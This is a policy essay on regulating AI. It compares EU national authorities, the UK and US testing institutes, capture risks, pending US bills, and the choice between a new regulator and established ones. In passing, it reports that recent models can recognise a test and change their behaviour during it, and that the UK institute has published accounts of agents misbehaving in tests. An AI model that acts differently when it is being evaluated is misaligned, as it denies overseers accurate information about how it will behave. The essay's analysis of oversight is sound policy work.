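Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office handles general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other AI systems the Act covers, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act let each country choose its own authorities, and countries have made different choices.

| Country | Main choice |
|---|---|
| Spain | A new AI supervisory agency, created in 2023 |
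| Germany | The Federal Network Agency, which dates from 1998 and regulates telecoms and energy |
| Italy | Its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies |
| Ireland | Fifteen existing authorities, with a new office to coordinate them |

The EU's AI Act offers something close to the fair comparison described at the start, because different kinds of institution enforce the same law. Spain created a new agency almost a year before the Act became law and two years before the EU's deadline for naming authorities. Germany chose an existing regulator but missed that deadline. An election and the need for a national law delayed it, so its choice of regulator was probably not the cause.

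Spain used the time to run a sandbox in which companies could test how the rules would apply to their AI systems, and the agency then published practical guides. These steps are useful preparation but not enforcement. Even in Spain, the government's 2025 draft law left some systems to existing bodies, including the data protection agency.

Neither new AI bodies nor established regulators have faced a serious test. The EU already bans a few uses of AI, but it has postponed most duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Until then, the number of fines in each country would mostly depend on whether it had received an unusual complaint.

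### The international bodies

The institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network can't demand access to a model or order a company to change one.

A small institute could still use the network to learn from Britain's tests instead of relying on what a developer says. European networks seem to have given similar help to the regulators that Gilardi and Maggetti studied.

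The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025. The panel summarises AI research for governments and doesn't regulate anyone. It may give countries without an institute a source of advice that doesn't come from companies or the richest states, but it is too new for anyone to know whether governments will use it.

### Can an institute criticise a company it depends on?

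Britain's institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. This creates a risk of capture even if nobody offers its staff a job or a favour.

Suppose an institute expects to test ten more models from a company and gives each test a value of 1. It has found a fault, and publishing a critical report would be worth 3 to the public. But the report would also raise the chance that the company ends its access by 40 percentage points. The expected loss is

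0.4 × 10 = 4,

so even an institute that cares only about public safety might soften the report or keep it private. If the law guaranteed access, the expected loss would be zero and the institute would publish.

The arrangement also affects what the institute learns, because a company could submit its models late, allow only a few days for testing or withhold a version that it uses internally. According to Schwab and colleagues, independent evaluators complain that access is inconsistent and that companies give them days instead of weeks to test.

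The institutes mainly reply that they are not regulators. When Britain launched its institute, the government said it would not declare any system safe and that developers would remain responsible for releasing their models. On this view, cooperation gives the public an extra check. The AI Security Institute presents its close work with companies as a strength, because it can examine models that outsiders can't see.

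This reply is fairly convincing for an evaluator that has no legal right to access a model. A company that withdrew its models would also risk the government making tests compulsory. The institute can test freely downloadable models without permission, and it has already published its account of agents misbehaving during tests. But readers can't tell from published criticism what an institute chose to leave out. The argument would also be weaker if ministers treated an institute's tests as a reason not to regulate.

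Funding creates a similar problem at another new British body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute. The government plans to invest £100 million in the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). These free resources may help the lab prepare for a biological threat sooner, but it may find it difficult to criticise the two companies' models while depending on them so heavily.

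Secrecy and political control create a different risk, that the White House could soften the American centre's findings to help technology companies. The companies would then have captured the centre through the president's staff. Guaranteed access to models would not prevent this, and the centre would also need the freedom to publish.

### How the bodies score so far

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) tries to rate several AI governance arrangements on qualities such as legitimacy and accountability. The US Food and Drug Administration, an established regulator, did well. By early 2025 it had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, keeps a public database of problems and can order recalls. Rost rates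 its legitimacy as "adequate", partly because outside experts can check the evidence for each device.

But these devices are easier to regulate than the models Britain's institute tests. Most do one narrow task, and none of the authorised devices used generative AI. Rost points out that six cases can't show whether an arrangement is weak because of its design or because the AI it oversees is harder to understand. The ratings also come from one person.

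The table below applies the four yardsticks to the bodies in this section and has the same weaknesses. The entries for capture describe risks because none of the evidence would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving it.

| Body | Capture | Capacity | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Moderate risk, because companies control access | Strong on testing, with no power to compel | Helped by publishing, weakened by having no statute | Fast to start testing |
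| US centre | Risk of political interference that favours companies | Weak | Falling since it stopped publishing | Too early to judge after its recent changes |
| NSA's model testing | Too secret to judge | Probably strong | Weak outside government | Fast to set up |
| EU AI Office | Too early | Strong powers, limited staff | Clear legal basis, few decisions | First formal cases reported for about four months after its powers began |
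| US Federal Trade Commission | Too early on AI | Broad powers, no AI testing rules | Long-standing legal basis | Investigating within months |
| Financial regulators with AI guidance | Too early on AI | Strong over licensed firms, weak over developers | Existing legal basis | Fast where old powers apply |
| Spain's AI agency | Too early | Too early | Clear legal basis, few decisions | Early to open, little to enforce yet |

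The legitimacy entries are the least certain because no survey like Jongen and Scholte's covers all these institutions. The entries instead describe each body's legal authority and openness, which may affect whether people accept its decisions.

The British and American institutes are the most informative pair because they opened at the same time to do similar work. One received steady funding and kept publishing, while the other lost two directors in a year and stopped publishing. The difference between these two new bodies is at least as large as any difference in the table between new and established ones.

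Even well-funded evaluators may find their work getting harder. Rost cites evidence that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour during it. Inspectors can usually assume that a bank's accounts or a reactor's pipes won't change because of an inspection, but an AI institute can't assume this about a model. It may therefore need to keep checking models after their release, when it has even less right of access than before.

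## Should AI have a new regulator, an established one, or both?

An institute can keep checking an AI model after its release only if it has access, and a law is the surest way to guarantee that. Lawmakers disagree about which body should hold such powers. Some want a new AI regulator, some want established regulators to do the work, and others want a central technical body to help the established regulators.

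### The main positions

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from companies that broke safety standards. The best argument for this is that a model's most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, exist before anyone has chosen a use for it. A regulator of medicines or banks would see the model only after that choice, if at all.

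That year Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, called for a new agency with more flexible methods in *The three challenges of AI regulation*, an essay for the Brookings Institution. He thought that agencies from the industrial era made rules too slowly and rigidly for AI. He was warier of licences than Altman, because they can protect the companies that already hold them.

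Andrew Tutt's law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposes a new agency to regulate algorithms. Tutt expected courts to struggle when nobody could explain why an algorithm had failed. The agency would sort algorithms by how hard they were to predict and explain, and would require approval before sale only for the most dangerous. Tutt also described milder versions that would mainly set standards or require disclosure.

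The British government's 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. A central team would monitor risks and help the regulators coordinate. The government rejected a new AI regulator because it would overlap with the existing ones and confuse companies.

Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer opposed Tutt's idea by name in a June 2023 essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. Thierer, who worked at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued in several papers that the agencies that regulate cars, medicines and aircraft already understand the harms in their fields. The car safety regulator can order a recall whether the fault is in the brakes or the software.

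Public Knowledge, a US consumer group, proposed combining a new institution with established ones in a 2018 paper by Ryan Clough. A new federal authority would develop expertise in AI and lend it to other agencies, which would keep their own powers. Clough argued that almost every agency would eventually need this expertise and few would have the resources to develop it alone.

Several of these positions have changed.

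| Who | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 2023: a new agency should license powerful AI | 2025: told senators that compulsory approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| British government | 2023: existing regulators, with no new law at first | 2024: a new government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but no regulator has that power yet |
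| Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | 2023: a new independent body should license AI | 2025: the Energy Department should test it |
| Public Knowledge | 2018: a central body should advise other agencies | 2026: the government should set binding safety standards |

Public Knowledge later signed a letter with many other groups to ask Senate leaders for compulsory independent audits (ARI (2026)). The letter does not specify which body should enforce the standards, so Public Knowledge may still favour a mixture.

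### What Congress is considering

The bills before Congress give most of the work to existing departments.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938, 2025) | Energy Department | Compulsory testing before release |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363, 2026) | The existing US testing centre | Voluntary testing, with no power to make rules or fine |
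| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | Safety rules, licences for private auditors, emergency orders |
| Draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (September 2026) | Still in dispute | Blocking unsafe models, subject to challenge in court |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | Not named in the announcement | Fines and emergency orders |

None of the three bills with a published text would create a freestanding agency. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put a testing programme inside the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department runs the national laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons, so it has secure buildings and experience with secret tests. A company that released an advanced model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day,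 according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The test results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations to Congress on licensing and certification, so the government would test models before choosing a regulator.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) announced in July, would rely more on private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency, even one a company used only internally. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would let states adopt stronger rules, and its announcement stresses government oversight (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

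Another plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from nuclear safety and bank supervision. Within six months, existing agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies while those companies built their models. This would solve the problem of late and limited access, but examiners who spend years beside the same engineers may start to share their assumptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also stations inspectors at plants, limits how long each can stay at one site.

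None of this is close to becoming law. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI expressly rejected compulsory licensing, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported in September that the House Speaker planned no action before the November election. A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

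### Models and uses are different problems

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "AI" as one thing to regulate. Altman was talking about a few very capable models, while Thierer's examples are mostly products such as cars and medical devices.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and testing them requires rare skills. Suppose that testing one new model takes 20 specialists and that 12 sector regulators need the results. If each regulator built its own team, the government would need 240 specialists instead of the 20 needed for one shared team. A fault in the model can also spread to every product built on it, so it makes sense to look for the fault once, in the model itself.

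But the shared team couldn't decide whether a hospital should accept a tool that misses 2% of tumours. That depends on how many tumours doctors miss, what other tests patients receive and how much harm a false alarm causes. A medical regulator already deals with such questions. This is a good reason to have one technical body regulate models and to leave their uses to established regulators, roughly as the EU has done.

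Some cases don't clearly belong to either kind of regulator. An AI agent might move a customer's money, book a flight and order medicine, so three regulators would each be responsible for part of what it did. A company can also retrain a freely downloadable model until it behaves quite differently from the version the technical body tested. Any division of work needs a rule for who takes the lead in such cases, or each regulator may wait for another to act.

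### Testing the arguments

**Many established regulators lack technical staff**, and some are getting weaker. President Trump's June order made three bodies responsible for setting up secret AI tests, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

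A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as an established one. Britain's AI Security Institute built a strong team because ministers gave it money and computing power, and an established regulator with the same support might have done so too. Some of the necessary knowledge doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for a federal law for relying on severe-risk evaluations and outside audits whose methods have yet to be developed. Without those methods, no regulator, new or old, could enforce the requirements well.

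**Whether a single new body is easier to capture depends on how the alternatives work.** Suppose an industry has a 20% chance of capturing any given regulator, regardless of whether it captures the others.

| Arrangement | What the industry needs to capture | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | That regulator | 20% |
| Five regulators, and a company can choose which one approves its product | Any one of the five | 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% |
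| Five regulators, and all must approve the product | All five | 0.2⁵ = 0.03% |

Some American banks could switch regulators. A company whose AI tool needs approval for both medical safety and privacy has less room to do this because both regulators must agree, though that requirement will also block more good products. A regulator of the AI models themselves, whether new or established, would oversee only a few rich companies, so there is a serious risk that they would capture it.

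**AI has too many uses for one regulator to oversee.** This is the strongest argument against a single AI agency, but it applies only to regulating how AI is used, not to regulating the models themselves. A body that tested whether models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks wouldn't need to understand mortgage lending or breast cancer screening.

**Founding a new regulator takes too long.** New regulators often need several years to become competent, while AI changes quickly. The British institute found that AI performance doubled every eight months in some areas, a rate that would increase it about 23-fold in three years. However, an established regulator without power over AI developers also has to wait for a law, which can take longer than hiring staff.

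The FRONTIER Act shows how lawmakers can make the delay worse. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the July version creates the under secretary in one line of its definitions. The new official would have 180 days to write rules for developers and auditors and set up confidential reporting, but the bill provides no budget or special hiring powers. An earlier draft gave much of this work to the existing testing centre, with $100 million a year and higher pay for experts. The sponsors may fix this in an updated version. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of it in November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service).

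### Lessons from international institutions

Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked a similar question, whether one international body or several should govern AI. They looked at earlier arrangements for trade, the environment and other problems, and identified six considerations.

| Consideration | One central body | Several bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Has more influence over states and other institutions | Each has less influence |
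| Cost and participation | One set of meetings, which small countries can afford | Duplicated work that favours rich countries |
| Slowness and brittleness | Slow to create and change, and one failure affects everything | The others can continue if one fails |
| Breadth or depth | Must often weaken its rules so that everyone will join | A small group can agree on strict rules |
| Forum shopping | Countries have fewer places to take a dispute | Countries can choose the friendliest body |
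| Coordination | Easier to keep rules consistent | Rules may conflict |

Conflicts between separate bodies can do damage. The ozone treaty led manufacturers to replace the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and many switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators listed hydrofluorocarbons as a problem in 1997, but the ozone treaty's members did not agree to cut them until 2016.

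Forum shopping can favor powerful countries. In the 1980s, rich countries moved negotiations on patents and copyright from a United Nations agency into trade talks, where they had more bargaining power and could enforce the result with trade penalties. But moving to another forum can also allow progress on an issue that one country is blocking.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be very useful if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that a badly designed one that countries couldn't easily change might be worse than having several bodies. They recommended watching whether the existing bodies start to coordinate or conflict before deciding to centralise.

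The trade-off between breadth and depth is less of a problem within one country, because a company can't opt out of a national law the way a state can refuse to join a treaty. But brittleness matters just as much within a country. When the Trump administration told the American testing centre to stop publishing, other government bodies could still investigate AI companies. If a single AI regulator had held all the powers, one decision could have silenced it. That is a reason to leave some overlap between regulators, even though it costs more.

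### A design decision: giving test results consequences

Suppose a government's advisory institute tests a new AI model and finds that it gives dangerous help with biological weapons. The institute recommends a safeguard, but the developer refuses to add it. If the government wants such findings to have consequences in future, it has three main options.

| | Give the institute penalties | Make an established regulator respond | Found a new regulator |
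|---|---|---|---|
| Law needed | A statute with duties for developers, powers to fine and a right of appeal | A duty to answer each report, permission to share evidence and, if missing, power over developers | A full founding law, with leadership, funding, powers and appeals |
| Likely delay | Two to three years | About one year if the regulator already has power over developers, two to three if not | Three to five years |
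| Capture risk | Less dependence on voluntary access, but companies have more reason to lobby | Companies must influence two bodies, but the regulator may have older ties to them | High at first if the body relies on companies for staff and information |
| Way of failing | Companies stop sharing information freely, and the institute judges its own tests | The regulator answers every report and does nothing | The body opens without enough money or staff, or a later government closes it |

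The delays are rough estimates. Politics can make any of them much longer, as it did with Britain's online safety law.

Letting the institute impose penalties makes the best use of the expertise it already has. But a company that expects a fine will start sending lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. The institute would also write the test, run it and punish the companies that failed. Having a separate panel decide on penalties would make the process fairer but slower.

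American transport safety provides a model for the second option. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make rules or fine anyone, so its investigators can be blunt without having to defend a penalty in court. When the board sends a recommendation to the Transportation Secretary, the law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal.

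However, a regulator that must respond to recommendations can still decline to act on them. After a train collision in 1969, the board began urging railroads to install technology that could stop a train automatically. Congress didn't require it until 2008, after another collision killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing it in 2020. To avoid such delays, the government could let a safeguard proposed by the institute take effect after 90 days unless the regulator published its reasons for rejecting it. A captured regulator could still reject the safeguard, but it would have to defend that decision publicly.

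A new regulator could still be worth the wait if it acted on more of the findings. Suppose the institute makes two serious findings a year. An established regulator is ready after one year and acts on half of them, while a new one is ready after three years and acts on 80%. After *t* years, the established regulator has acted on *t* − 1 findings and the new one on 1.6 × (*t* − 3). The new regulator would take about 6.3 years to catch up, and some of the findings it missed might have been the most important ones.

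The second option therefore looks best for a government that has a suitable regulator. The government should also let the institute fine developers, but only for refusing access or hiding information. Whether a company has handed over a model is easy to prove, so the institute wouldn't be judging its own tests. A new regulator becomes more attractive if the only established candidate also has to promote the AI industry, or if no existing body has experience with the developers.

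A bill in Congress would rule out much of this arrangement. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would bar every level of government from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gives the testing centre. There is a serious argument for this restriction, since pilots report mistakes to a NASA programme partly because the aviation regulator generally won't use the reports to punish them. But the aviation regulator can also inspect airlines directly. No federal body has a similar right to inspect AI models, so under H.R. 9363 the centre could discover a serious danger and be the only part of government that knew the details.

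### Safeguards for the chosen body

A law can protect a body from abolition, but this helps only if the law also enables the body to do useful work. H.R. 9363 would establish the American centre by statute, and the House Science Committee approved a bill to do this in June 2026 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). But the substitute text makes publishing test results optional and ends the centre's legal basis after five years. Under this text, the centre would also have to both measure risks and support American leadership in AI, which comes close to a dual mandate. A stronger law would guarantee the centre access to models and require it to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details.

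Funding needs protection from both politicians and companies. H.R. 9363 authorises $20 million a year, but Congress would have to vote for the money each year. A compulsory levy on developers would be steadier, but if five companies paid equal shares, each would provide 20% of the budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid towards the regulator that failed to restrain it. The law should fix the levy by formula and have the tax authority collect it, so that no company can bargain over its payment. The law should also set a minimum budget that the body's director can't decline, to avoid a repeat of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding dispute.

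Directors need enough time to make unpopular decisions. A fixed term of five or six years would outlast one US presidential term, and a board with staggered terms would stop one government from replacing all its members at once. The American centre has no such protection. In April 2026, a director who had come from Anthropic, a company in dispute with the administration, lasted only days, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). H.R. 9363 would still let the Commerce Secretary choose the director and sets no term of office. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary appoint the new under secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. Even fixed terms offer limited protection in the United States, because the president can dismiss some agency heads at will,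 including the consumer bureau's.

Pay is a harder problem, because leading AI companies offer experienced researchers far more than any government could. H.R. 9363 would let the centre pay up to 15 experts outside the normal scales, capped at the vice president's salary. That could attract a few senior people but not a team the size of Britain's. Interesting work and access to unreleased models may persuade some others to accept less money for a few years.

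Short stays bring their own risks, which employment rules need to address. A researcher who arrives from an AI company may own shares in it that are hard to sell, and should then stay out of decisions about that company. A long ban on returning to the industry would put off many good recruits. De Chiara and Schwarz's narrower ban would here cover only testers who had examined a company's models and reported no faults. This could tempt testers to report trivial faults to avoid the ban, so a second team should check a sample of their results.
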